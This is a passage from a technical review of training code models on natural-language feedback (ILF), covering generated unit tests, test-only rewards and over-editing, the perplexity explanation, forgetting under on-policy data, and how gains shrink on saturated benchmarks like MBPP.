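Tao and colleagues trained the test writer in two stages, starting from an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of another model writing tests, then used reinforcement learning. A test earned nothing unless it failed on the buggy code and passed on the official repair. Beyond that, its reward depended on how well it separated up to eight other repairs that the researchers had already labelled correct or incorrect. They measured this by balanced accuracy:

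$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of correct repairs that pass} + \text{share of wrong repairs that fail}\right).$$

A test that accepts every repair, or rejects every repair, has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A test earned a reward of 0.2 if its balanced accuracy was below 0.8, 0.5 if it was between 0.8 and 1, and 1.0 if it sorted every repair correctly.

On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, 22.2% of the model's attempts before training produced a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the official repair. Fine-tuning raised this to 39.6% and reinforcement learning to 62.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8% without special training.

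Bad tests were worse than no tests. An untrained repair model solved 61.2% of the issues without tests, 57.3% with tests from the untrained test writer and 64.1% with tests from the trained one. The system submits any repair that passes, so the bad tests must have lowered the score by rejecting correct repairs, which the model then changed into incorrect ones.

In ILF, accepting a wrong refinement does more damage than rejecting a correct one, because the wrong refinement enters the training data, while developers can replace a lost example by sampling another. Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, so it isn't the ideal measure for an ILF filter. If 10% of refinements are correct, a filter that accepts all of the correct ones and rejects 90% of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.95, but 47% of the refinements it accepts are wrong. A filter that accepts only 70% of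 the correct ones and rejects 99% of the wrong ones has a lower balanced accuracy, 0.85, but only 11% of the refinements it accepts are wrong.

Tao and colleagues used ExecCritic's tests to guide repairs, not to select fine-tuning data. In their closest experiment to data selection, they trained the repair model with generated tests in place of official ones. The final model solved 70.9% of the issues, compared with 72.6% after training with official tests. The small gap is encouraging, but it doesn't show that generated tests are enough by themselves, because a repair still had to pass the official tests to earn the full reward. This limited the reward for wrong repairs that passed the generated tests.

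### Judging a test without running it

Running tests takes almost no time for a five-line MBPP program, but it can be slow for a large project that must be built first. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict three things about a new test from the code alone: whether the tests will run without errors once it is added, whether it will execute lines that the existing tests miss, and whether it will catch more planted bugs.

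Planted bugs are a good measure of a test because they show whether it rejects programs that are only slightly wrong. For instance, if `x > 0` is changed to `x >= 0` in the three-smallest-numbers program, the test in the task description misses the bug because its list has no zero. A test with the list −4, 0, 5, 6, 9 catches it, because the altered program returns 11 instead of 20. Liu and colleagues used planted bugs, among other criteria, to cut their HumanEval tests from 764 per task to about 16 while keeping most of their ability to catch wrong programs. A developer could therefore make ILF's filter much stricter with a dozen well-chosen tests per task.

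Bruches and colleagues trained models on about 22,000 examples in Java, Python and Go. Their best model, with 7 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 0.69 over the three questions, where 1 is perfect, up from 0.59 before training. On a separate set of newer projects, its scores for individual questions ranged from 0.54 to 0.71. A larger model judged all the samples in under three hours, while building and running the projects took several days.

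These predictions are too unreliable to replace running the tests when that is practical. Bruches and colleagues report that the model closely estimates the overall share of useful tests, but this is partly because its errors cancel out. For tests written by GPT-5, it predicts that 33% are useful, and the true figure is 36%. But it predicts 41% in Go, where the true figure is 67%, and 27% in Java, where it is 7%. The model could help a developer decide which of many generated tests are worth running, but it judges only tests, so the developer would still have to run the chosen ones to filter refinements.

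### What a test-only reward teaches

Even perfect tests check only what a program does, not how much it differs from the original. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of rewarding a code-repair model only for passing the tests. They planted single-line bugs in programs and trained Qwen models of three sizes with reinforcement learning.

During training, the smallest model's average repair grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. When the researchers asked it to fix 200 correct programs, it left 30.8% unchanged at the start of training and 20.5% near the end, so it had become more likely to treat correct code as buggy.

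Their alternative, PreciseCoder, adds a second reward. For each bug, it takes the official repair, swaps in the model's own edit for that bug, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for the fix, but it loses credit for any lines it changed unnecessarily. The table shows the results for the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters, on new tasks:

| Training | Bugs: repairs that pass | Bugs: lines edited | Bugs: share of edits needed | Correct code: left alone | Correct code: broken |
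|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 15.3 | 35.8% | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| Fine-tuning on selected samples | 41.2% | 10.2 | 39.7% | 34.9% | 19.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 30.0% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 | 64.9% | 48.0% | 13.5% |

The evidence that test-only rewards make models invent bugs is fairly strong, since the same drop appeared at all three model sizes. The evidence that they lead to larger edits is mixed. On new tasks, only the largest model edited more lines after test-only training than before it (7.9 against 7.4), and the two smaller models edited slightly fewer. The unnecessary changes were also mostly harmless as measured by the tests, because each model broke fewer correct programs after test-only training.

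The changes did more damage on real projects. Zhan and colleagues applied the official repair to projects in SWE-bench Verified, then asked the largest model to fix the issue anyway. The untrained version broke 11.0% of the projects, the test-only version 13.1% and the PreciseCoder version 8.9%.

ILF's final model can't learn to edit too much, because it never receives a failed program to edit. The refiner could learn to if developers rewarded only passing programs during training, but Chen and colleagues trained theirs on small human repairs. The fine-tuning row in the table is also reassuring, because fine-tuning led to smaller edits and resembles ILF's method more closely than reinforcement learning does. However, Zhan and colleagues took their fine-tuning method from a study of excessive editing, so it may have selected samples for small edits as well as for passing.

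ILF could also apply its edit-distance limit for human repairs to the refiner's output. This might produce better training examples, since a small edit stays close to the base model's own code. But it probably wouldn't remove many wrong programs, because Zhan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.14 between making a smaller edit and passing the tests. PreciseCoder's check is a better indicator of correctness, but it needs a known repair of the same faulty program. In ILF that would be the annotator's repair, and a developer who has one could train on it directly.

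### Filtering without tests

For summaries, which have no unit tests, Chen and colleagues had a model estimate the probability that each of five refinements incorporated the critique. They averaged its estimates across five wordings of the question and kept the refinement with the highest average.

Human evaluators preferred the judge's chosen refinement to a randomly selected one 56.0% of the time (±3 points), only slightly better than the 50% expected from random choice. Scores for single questions ranged from 50.0% to 58.0%, depending on the wording. Choosing the refinement most similar to the critique, as Scheurer and colleagues had done in 2022, scored 48.3%. Picking the longest refinement scored 65.0%, higher than every judge.

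This filter checks whether a refinement follows the critique, which the unit tests don't check, but it doesn't reliably measure whether the result is good. For code, a developer could use both the filter and the tests, and discard refinements that pass the tests without doing what the critique asked. That would remove some programs that pass by luck and some that were written from scratch, but it would also remove correct programs whenever the critique was wrong.

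ILF seemed to help with summaries despite the weak filter. After fine-tuning on 5,000 chosen refinements, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% after fine-tuning on the uncorrected drafts. Each figure has a margin of 1.7 points, so the gain is uncertain. If it is real, it probably came mostly from the refinements being better on average than the drafts, since the filter did little to pick out the best ones.

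## Why might refinements teach a model more than reference solutions do?

Fine-tuning CodeGen on 78 correct reference solutions lowered its pass@1 from 26% to 22%, while fine-tuning it on refinements for the same 78 tasks raised it to 36%. Both sets of programs pass the tests, so passing can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues at New York University think refinements are easier to learn from because they resemble code the model already writes. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin, and later experiments, mostly on other kinds of task, only partly support it.

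The 14-point gap between the two fine-tuned models is too large to be explained by the choice of test tasks, even with a standard error of 3 points. But the fall from 26% to 22% could be chance, and pass@10 rose by 4 points. So we mainly need to explain why the reference solutions didn't help, rather than why they did harm. Bad tuning is an unlikely reason, since ILF ran with the settings that had worked best for the reference solutions.

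### The perplexity analysis

*Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a program of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gives every token 0.01. A single improbable token makes little difference. If nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.9 and a twentieth has 0.001, the perplexity is only 1.6. A program with a perplexity of 100 must therefore have improbable tokens over much of its length.

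Chen and colleagues used CodeGen before any fine-tuning to compute the perplexity of the reference solutions, the human refinements and the refiner's refinements. They write that the three distributions "look similar", but that the reference solutions include more programs with a perplexity of 100 or above. They conclude from this that CodeGen probably learns more easily from refinements, and that fine-tuning on refinements changes the weights less.

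The fine-tuning loss gives some support to the second conclusion. The model computes a score for each candidate token, and training raises the target token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.2 at $p = 0.8$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, about five times as large. Most of an improbable program's tokens therefore have a large effect on the weights, including those that only reflect its author's variable names or spacing.

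Chen and colleagues also point out that refinements repair the kinds of bugs the model produces. In the three-smallest-numbers refinement, for example, CodeGen wrote every line except the inserted filter. Those lines are probably already fairly likely under the model, so most of the training update comes from the filter. A reference solution that used another method would spread the update over the whole program.

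If refinements help because they are close to what the model already writes, the model's own correct programs should be the best training data, since nothing is closer. If refinements help because they repair bugs, those programs should do worse than refinements, since they correct nothing. A developer could test this on tasks that the model solves only occasionally, by training one copy on its successes and another on refinements of its failures. The MBPP experiment did not include this comparison.

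### Why InstructGPT's rewrites did worse

CodeGen's score dropped after fine-tuning on either set of InstructGPT's refinements, and a reviewer asked whether InstructGPT's programs were too unlike CodeGen's. *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses* agrees, explaining that InstructGPT often ignored the failed program and wrote its own solution, so CodeGen had to learn "a completely different way of solving the problem". The paper's own refiner had learned from human repairs that stayed as close as possible to the original program.

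This fits the closeness explanation, but it is based on reading InstructGPT's output rather than measuring it. The perplexity histogram leaves out InstructGPT's programs, although adding them would have taken one more run of the same script.

The later runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as refiners are harder to explain this way. Neither model was trained specifically to make small repairs, yet CodeGen scored 34% and 32% after fine-tuning on their refinements. Perhaps they followed the human critiques and edited lightly. If they rewrote the programs as freely as InstructGPT did, rewriting can't explain InstructGPT's lower scores. The edit distances would show which happened, but Chen and colleagues don't report them.

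### How well does closeness explain the scores?

The perplexity difference appears only at the improbable end of the histogram, and Chen and colleagues don't say how many programs it involves. If a few strange reference solutions lowered the score, removing them and retraining should bring it close to 36%. If the score stayed near 22%, that would count against the explanation.

A better test would vary only closeness, and the researchers already had the data for it. About 19% of the refiner's 3,840 attempts passed, or roughly nine for each of the 78 solved tasks, and they picked one per task at random. They could instead have trained one model on the most probable refinement for each task and another on the least probable, with the same tasks, critiques and refiner. Running stricter tests on both sets first would help show whether the improbable refinements are also wrong more often.

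Ranking the sources by score doesn't settle much either, because it only separates the four best from the three worst, which are the reference solutions and the two sets from InstructGPT. The differences among the four best (32% to 36%) are too small to interpret. All four are revisions of CodeGen's own programs, written by people or by models that had a human critique. They could therefore do better because closeness matters, because repairing the model's own bugs matters, or because human critiques lead to better programs.

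Greater confidence may explain part of ILF's gain, and the reverse effect could have held back the model trained on reference solutions. Fine-tuning on programs to which a model assigns low probability could spread its probability over more alternatives, making its first attempts worse but sets of ten attempts more varied. The reference-trained model's scores are consistent with this, as its pass@1 fell while its pass@10 rose.

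Chen and colleagues found a similar puzzle with summaries. Fine-tuning on 5,000 refinements gave a higher win rate than fine-tuning on human summaries (31.3% against 28.9%), even though the human summaries were generally better. To explain this, they compared a model trained on 1,000 refinements with one trained on 1,000 human summaries. The first had a much lower loss on new refinements than the second had on new human summaries, which they take to mean that the model approximates refinements more easily.

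The comparison is weak evidence because the two losses come from different texts. Model-written text is usually more predictable than human text, so its loss would probably be lower even if the model had learned nothing useful. Closeness also wasn't enough to produce good summaries. Fine-tuning on the unedited drafts, which came from the same OpenAI model as the refinements, gave the lowest score of the three, though the margins of error are wide enough to leave the ranking uncertain.

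### On-policy data and forgetting

Since 2025, researchers have studied closeness mainly because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses existing skills while learning a new one. If distant training data causes forgetting, the reference solutions may have taught CodeGen something about the tasks while weakening its general programming ability. The three studies below train models mostly on tasks other than programming, so they are only indirect evidence about ILF.

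Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, varied the source of the training data while keeping only correct answers. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game (Countdown). One version of each model learned from the answers of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A second learned from correct answers that it had written itself before training, which is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A third used reinforcement learning, which draws new answers from the model throughout training. The table shows the first and third versions of the two larger models. "Gain" is the improvement on the new task and "drop" is the average loss on the others, both in percentage points:

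| Model and new task | Larger model's answers: gain | Drop | Reinforcement learning: gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

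Reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting in every row, but on instruction following, both models gained about 7 points more from training on the larger model's answers than from reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues at Princeton attribute the difference in forgetting to on-policy data. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference in most cases. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm also forgot little, though it learned less.

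The results for rejection-sampling fine-tuning are the most relevant to ILF. Training on the model's own answers still caused severe forgetting when all the answers were collected before training. When the researchers sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the two Qwen models learned at least about as much as from the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. The ILF paper describes its method as "an online and on-policy training signal", but the refinements were collected once, before training, and a separate refiner wrote them. The Princeton results suggest that such data wouldn't prevent forgetting.

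The Princeton team's theory doesn't distinguish ILF's data from other fine-tuning data either. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises $\text{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_\theta)$, which averages over the training data, so the model has to move probability to wherever the data lies. Reinforcement learning in effect minimises $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi^*)$, which averages over the model's own samples. In a simulation with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, fine-tuning had lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old curve by the time it gained 0.9 on the new one, while reinforcement learning kept the old curve largely intact. However, when the starting model had only one curve, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than fine-tuning (0.70 against 0.64). ILF uses the fine-tuning loss no matter who writes the programs, so any protection against forgetting would have to come from starting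 closer to the target.

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replays the model's own outputs as reminders of earlier tasks. When a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned a series of tasks without reminders, its score for retaining the earlier ones was −13.93, where zero means no forgetting. Mixing in the model's own answers to earlier tasks improved the score to −2.29 with a replay budget of 1% and to −0.65 with a budget of 10%. The paper reports that the 1% result cuts forgetting by 46% compared with ordinary replay, which implies a score of about −4.2 for ordinary replay. So most of the benefit came from having reminders at all, and a smaller part from having the model write them. Replaying low-scoring answers was worse than ordinary replay. This seems to show that the quality of the answers also matters, though the paper takes it as proof that the benefit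 comes from the on-policy distribution.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that on-policy data prevents forgetting. They argue that earlier comparisons used learning rates too high for ordinary fine-tuning. On a task about choosing software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered a Qwen model's score on the new skill by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on old skills. They also repeated the Princeton team's worst case, Llama 8B on MMLU, and found settings that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

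The Princeton team had also tried a lower learning rate, which reduced forgetting but left the model short of its best score on the new task. They compared only two rates, whereas Joshi and colleagues tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size in their main experiments, so I would give more weight to the later result.

Joshi and colleagues then compared ordinary fine-tuning with an on-policy method called self-distillation fine-tuning. In this method the model answers a question by itself, while a slowly updated copy that has the correct demonstration in its prompt supplies the target probabilities for each token of the answer. The researchers chose settings for each method by adding the gain on the new task to the change in old skills:

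| New task | Ordinary fine-tuning: gain | Drop | Self-distillation: gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Choosing software tools | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods were about equal on the first two tasks, and self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam. It also worked across a wider range of learning rates, which helps anyone who can't run a long search. On-policy data therefore seems to help sometimes, but much less than it would appear to in a comparison at one badly chosen learning rate.

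The old skills in this study included programming, which the researchers measured on MBPP and HumanEval. Most of the forgetting occurred in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code or mathematical solutions, while multiple-choice scores were more stable. Code models may therefore be more prone to forgetting than multiple-choice scores would indicate.

Severe forgetting is still an unlikely explanation for CodeGen's 22%. The highest learning rate in the MBPP search was $10^{-5}$, which was the Princeton team's *low* setting, and training lasted at most 15 updates. Learning rates don't carry over exactly between models, so this comparison is only a rough guide. Scoring the ILF model and the reference-solution model on HumanEval, which neither was trained on, would show directly whether training on the reference solutions had reduced CodeGen's general programming skill.

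## Do the gains shrink as base models get stronger, and why?

On an easy benchmark like MBPP, the gains have to shrink, because a stronger model has fewer failures left to fix. It is harder to tell whether critiques themselves become less useful. Chen and colleagues at New York University tested ILF for code on only one base model, CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, so their results can't show a trend. A few other studies have each applied one training method to several base models, but their results conflict.

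### How large a gain to expect

When ILF raised CodeGen's pass@1 from 26% to 36%, it removed 10/74, or 13.5%, of the model's failures. If training removes a share $r$ of the failures of a model with pass rate $p$, then

$$\text{gain} = r(1-p).$$

If ILF removed the same share $r$ of failures from a model that starts at 90%, the model would gain only 1.4 percentage points.

One could also assume that ILF multiplies the odds of success by a constant. CodeGen's odds rose by a factor of 1.6, from 0.35 successes per failure to 0.56. The same factor would raise a 90% success rate to 93.5%. The theory favours neither assumption, but under both the gain shrinks as base models get stronger.

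A gain of 1.4 points is also too small to detect on ILF's 100 test tasks. If the per-task differences between the two models have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 1 point, so the gain could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 430 test tasks. With a standard deviation of 0.2, they would need about 1,700, and MBPP has only 974 tasks.

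A smaller gain in percentage points doesn't show that a method works worse on stronger models. The share of failures removed is a fairer comparison, but it can also mislead if some failures can't be fixed.

### Three base models from 2023

In *LeDex*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained three open models, StarCoder-15B, CodeLlama-7B and CodeLlama-13B (the numbers are billions of parameters), in the same way. They sampled 20 programs for each of about 12,000 tasks from MBPP, APPS and CodeContests. They gave GPT-3.5 the failed programs, each with its error message or failed test, and asked it to explain the fault and rewrite the program. They ran the tests on the rewrites and kept the 13,735 explanations whose rewrite passed. They fine-tuned each base model on these explanations and rewrites, along with the sampled programs that were correct the first time.

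Unlike ILF, LeDex includes the failed program and the test result in the prompt when it trains a model on a refinement, so the model learns to repair programs as well as to write them. The table therefore gives two MBPP scores for each model. The first is pass@1 on the first attempt, and the second also counts a failed attempt as a success if the model repairs it in one try. "Before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning.

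| Base model | Score | Before | After | Gain | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-15B | First attempt | 37.70 | 47.41 | 9.71 | 16% |
| CodeLlama-7B | First attempt | 38.21 | 48.87 | 10.66 | 17% |
| CodeLlama-13B | First attempt | 42.88 | 52.43 | 9.55 | 17% |
| StarCoder-15B | With one repair | 40.64 | 56.66 | 16.02 | 27% |
| CodeLlama-7B | With one repair | 43.98 | 58.07 | 14.09 | 25% |
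| CodeLlama-13B | With one repair | 49.68 | 61.78 | 12.10 | 24% |

The first-attempt gains show no trend, but we can learn little about critiques from them. Jiang and colleagues trained another copy of CodeLlama-7B only on writing programs, without explanations or refinements. Its first attempts were slightly worse on MBPP (46.2% against 48.9%) and slightly better on HumanEval (40.1% against 37.0%). Over all four benchmarks, the two versions averaged 40.4% and 39.9%. The explanations and refinements therefore did not visibly improve the model's first attempts.

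This control is close to the comparison with rejection-sampling fine-tuning that the ILF experiment lacked, although the correct programs seem to have come from more than one model. It doesn't show how ILF itself would compare, because ILF trains the model to write the refinement directly from the task, whereas LeDex trains it to write refinements only when the prompt includes a failed program.

LeDex's explanations did help with repair, but the gain fell from 16 points for the weakest model to 12 for the strongest. Most of this decline is the ceiling effect, since the share of failures removed fell only from 27% to 24%. LeDex then added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded both the explanation and the repaired code. After this stage, the gain no longer shrank as models got stronger. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the share of failed programs that each model could repair was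 10.6, 11.3 and 10.9 points higher than before any training.

These models were all weak by current standards, and their MBPP scores before training differ by only 5 points. Comparing them would not reveal a trend that appears as baseline scores rise from 40% to 90%.

### Two stronger base models

*RefineCoder* covers a higher range. Its researchers started with programming instructions and answers written by GPT-4o, and fine-tuned two base models on them: DeepSeek-Coder, with 6.7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion. They then repeated the following steps three times:

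1. The current model writes five programs for each instruction.
2. A judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compares these and the existing answer in pairs. The researchers turn its verdicts into one score per program and add a point if the program runs.
3. If one of the model's own programs comes first, it replaces the existing answer in the training data.
4. If the existing answer comes first, the same Qwen model critiques the best of the new programs. The training example then consists of the instruction, that program, the critique and the existing answer.
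5. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the updated data.

The method uses no unit tests. The "refinement" in the fourth step is often GPT-4o's answer rather than a repair of the model's program, so part of the gain could come from GPT-4o. The table gives pass@1 before the first repetition and after the third. BigCodeBench-hard tests more complex programming in two formats.

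| Benchmark | DeepSeek: before | After | Gain | Qwen: before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8 | 75.0 | 1.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 1.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 67.7 | 70.7 | 3.0 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 3.1 |
| MBPP | 77.5 | 80.2 | 2.7 | 79.4 | 85.2 | 5.8 |
| MBPP+ | 65.1 | 67.2 | 2.1 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 7.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.6 | 14.2 | 0.6 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| BigCodeBench-hard, instructions | 18.2 | 20.3 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 19.6 | 1.4 |
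| BigCodeBench-hard, completion | 10.1 | 15.5 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.0 |
| Average | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 3.0 |

On average the stronger model, Qwen, gained more, and its failures fell by a larger share (6.3% against 4.5%). But this depends entirely on MBPP and MBPP+. Over the other five scores, DeepSeek gained 2.5 points on average and Qwen 1.4. On MBPP+, where Qwen had its largest gain, the two models started level, so the difference there can't be due to a stronger start.

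There are other reasons to distrust the comparison. The researchers trained DeepSeek on 80,000 examples but Qwen on only 20,000, to save time. The judge and critic also came from the Qwen family, which may have suited the Qwen model better. Critiques may also have contributed little to Qwen's gain on MBPP. When the researchers trained the Qwen base model with ORPO, a method that uses pairs of high- and low-ranked programs and needs no critiques, it scored 84.4%, less than one point below the final RefineCoder model. However, they report that removing the critique examples from the main method lowered its average score.

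*Critique-Coder* also reports a larger gain for a larger model. The version with 4 billion parameters improved on its starting model by 2.4 points on average, and the version with 8 billion improved by 3.5. However, only 20% of the training data was practice at judging programs. The larger model may have benefited more from the other 80%, which was ordinary reinforcement learning data.

### When the advantage grows with size

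In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) provide the best-controlled comparison, because they vary model size within one family and run each size three times. After each failed attempt, their method, SDPO, gives the model the error message or failed test, or one of its own correct answers if it has found one. The model reassesses every token of the attempt with this text in its prompt, and training moves the predictions it makes without the text towards those it makes with it. They compare SDPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses only the pass/fail result.

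With the smallest Qwen3 models, SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, the largest tested, SDPO scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench and GRPO scored 41.2%. In the older Qwen2.5 family, SDPO did worse than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters and better at 7 billion. Adding the pass/fail signal to SDPO helped the smallest Qwen3 model considerably but slightly hurt the 8-billion version. The researchers' explanation is that a weak model misreads the text it receives, so its reassessments are unreliable.

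This is good evidence that text becomes more valuable relative to pass/fail results as small models grow. It is weaker evidence about critiques, because the text was mostly program output and the model had to work out the explanation itself. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters. The models were also trained and scored on the same 131 questions, with half of the tests visible during training, so the scores partly measure how well each model learned those questions.

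*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tried the same kind of training on a 120-billion-parameter model, using tasks from KernelBench, a set of problems about writing fast code for graphics processors. The model scored 26.3% with program output in the prompt and 30.4% without it. The three runs varied a lot, but the version without the output was ahead by 3 to 5 points in each. The paper suggests that the error messages may give a model of this size no new information. That could be right, but the experiment has no smaller model for comparison, so the cause might equally be the type of task or the way the researchers wrote the prompt.

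### Fewer failures, and more of them faulty

A stronger base model also leaves less training data, because ILF draws that data from tasks the model fails to solve. CodeGen left about 321 of MBPP's 974 tasks unsolved after 30 attempts each. A model that solved 97% of the 974 tasks would leave about 29 unsolved, and only about 20 of those would fall in the range that ILF used to train the final model. In the original experiment, about 37% of unsolved tasks yielded a training program. At that rate, the stronger model would have about seven programs to learn from.

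The shortage comes partly from using only tasks that the model never solved. ILF's algorithm requires only failed programs, which are much more plentiful. A model with a pass@1 of 90% would still write about 2,000 failed programs in 30 attempts at each of the 664 training tasks. Jiang and colleagues collected failures this way and got 4,794 different wrong programs from just 374 MBPP tasks. But many such failures would be on tasks that the model usually solves, and for those it can easily generate its own correct programs.

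Resampling is a low-compute alternative on harder tasks too, but it's unclear how well it works. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen et al., 2024) reports that a model that repairs its failed programs can match one that samples more than ten times as many. Olausson and colleagues found that repair saved far fewer samples when they counted every repair as a sample. Neither result shows whether resampling becomes more competitive with repair as models improve.

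The tasks that a strong model still fails are also more likely to have vague descriptions or wrong tests. The EvalPlus team rejected 11% of the hand-checked MBPP tasks, though some of those were solvable. If 2% of all tasks had tests that nobody could satisfy from the description alone, they would make up about 6% of the tasks that CodeGen left unsolved, and two thirds of those left by a model that solves 97%.

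ILF would handle such tasks badly. If the critic's feedback reveals what the tests require, the refinement will pass them, and the final model will learn to give an answer that the task description doesn't support. This would do little harm when 6% of the tasks are faulty, but it could cancel out the benefit when most are.

Strong models' scores suggest that MBPP had reached this point by the end of 2024. *RefineCoder* lists MBPP results for six leading models of that year:

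| Model | MBPP | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 90.5 | 77.0 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7 | 74.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4 | 74.3 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 72.2 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 | 73.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.6 | 73.5 | 29.1 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 378 tasks, the number left after the EvalPlus team removed some. Only 11 tasks separate the first model from the last. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 have the same MBPP score, although DeepSeek-V3 scored 7 points higher on LiveCodeBench. So MBPP could no longer distinguish between good code models, and a gain from critiques would have been just as hard to detect. Newer models presumably have even less room to improve. Researchers could check whether all six models fail the same tasks to find out how many of the remaining failures come from faulty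 tasks.

### Contamination

MBPP has been public since 2021, and models may have seen its tasks or close copies of them during training. This *contamination* can make the measured gains too small or too large. If the base model has memorised answers, its score before fine-tuning is too high and leaves less room for improvement, while copies of test tasks in the fine-tuning data inflate the gain.

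*RefineCoder* measured the second kind. For each benchmark task, it found the training example that shared the most word sequences, then averaged the overlap across tasks. On MBPP, its own training data scored 7.0, while three datasets used to train competing models scored between 17.7 and 19.5. Those three scored between 30.5 and 47.0 on HumanEval. On LiveCodeBench, every dataset scored below 3.2.

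The HumanEval figures are hard to explain without copying. The MBPP figures are less conclusive, because short tasks with stock phrasing will share some wording by chance. They are still a reason to compare gains between papers carefully, since a method can look better on MBPP just because its training data resembles the test. The check covers only the fine-tuning data, so it can't rule out that MBPP was in the original training data of DeepSeek-Coder or Qwen2.5-Coder.

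### Do critics have less to add?

To learn from feedback, a strong base model needs a critic who can see what it missed, and fewer people and models can do this as the base model improves. LeDex offers some evidence for this in an experiment where Jiang and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B on explanations and refinements from three sources. Training raised the model's combined score on MBPP and HumanEval after one repair by 14.1 points with data from GPT-3.5, 10.5 points with data from CodeLlama-34B, and 7.7 points with data that CodeLlama-7B had written itself.

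So almost half of the gain depended on having a stronger teacher. A developer training the best available model has no such teacher and would have to rely on people or the model itself. The remaining 7.7 points are encouraging for that case, but they were measured using a weak model on easy tasks, where tests could identify the good refinements.

Self-critique looks less promising for strong models in mathematics. *RefCritic* (2025) had three such models, including the reasoning model QwQ, evaluate their own answers to problems from the 2025 AIME competition. This helped little and sometimes did worse than majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers. A 14-billion-parameter critic trained for the task did better. With 32 answers per problem, it raised QwQ's score by 1.5 points over majority voting. That is less than half of one AIME problem, but the critic also helped two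 other models, both larger than itself.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) also found that critiques from weaker models improved stronger models' answers on reasoning and alignment tasks, as long as the critiques were good. A critic therefore doesn't have to be better at solving problems than the model it critiques. Neither paper tested this on code or fine-tuned the stronger model on the revised answers.

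### Stronger models as better refiners

Stronger models are better at repairing programs. When Jiang and colleagues asked models without further training to explain and then fix their own failed MBPP programs, StarCoder-15B succeeded 4.4% of the time, CodeLlama-7B 6.7%, CodeLlama-13B 10.2% and GPT-3.5 28.9%. The true difference is probably larger, because GPT-3.5 had solved more of the easy tasks on its first attempt, which left it with harder failures to repair.

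Stronger models also need critiques less often. In the planted-error experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a comment on the error helped Qwen3-8B by 35 points and Gemini 3 Flash by only 9. But the comment removed 61% of Qwen's failures and 68% of Gemini's, so by this measure the stronger model made slightly better use of the comments. Its gain was smaller only because it had fewer failures to fix.

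Chen and colleagues at New York University also expected more capable refiners to help, but their later runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no benefit. Those runs are weak evidence of how a strong base model would respond, because the final model was still CodeGen, tested on MBPP.

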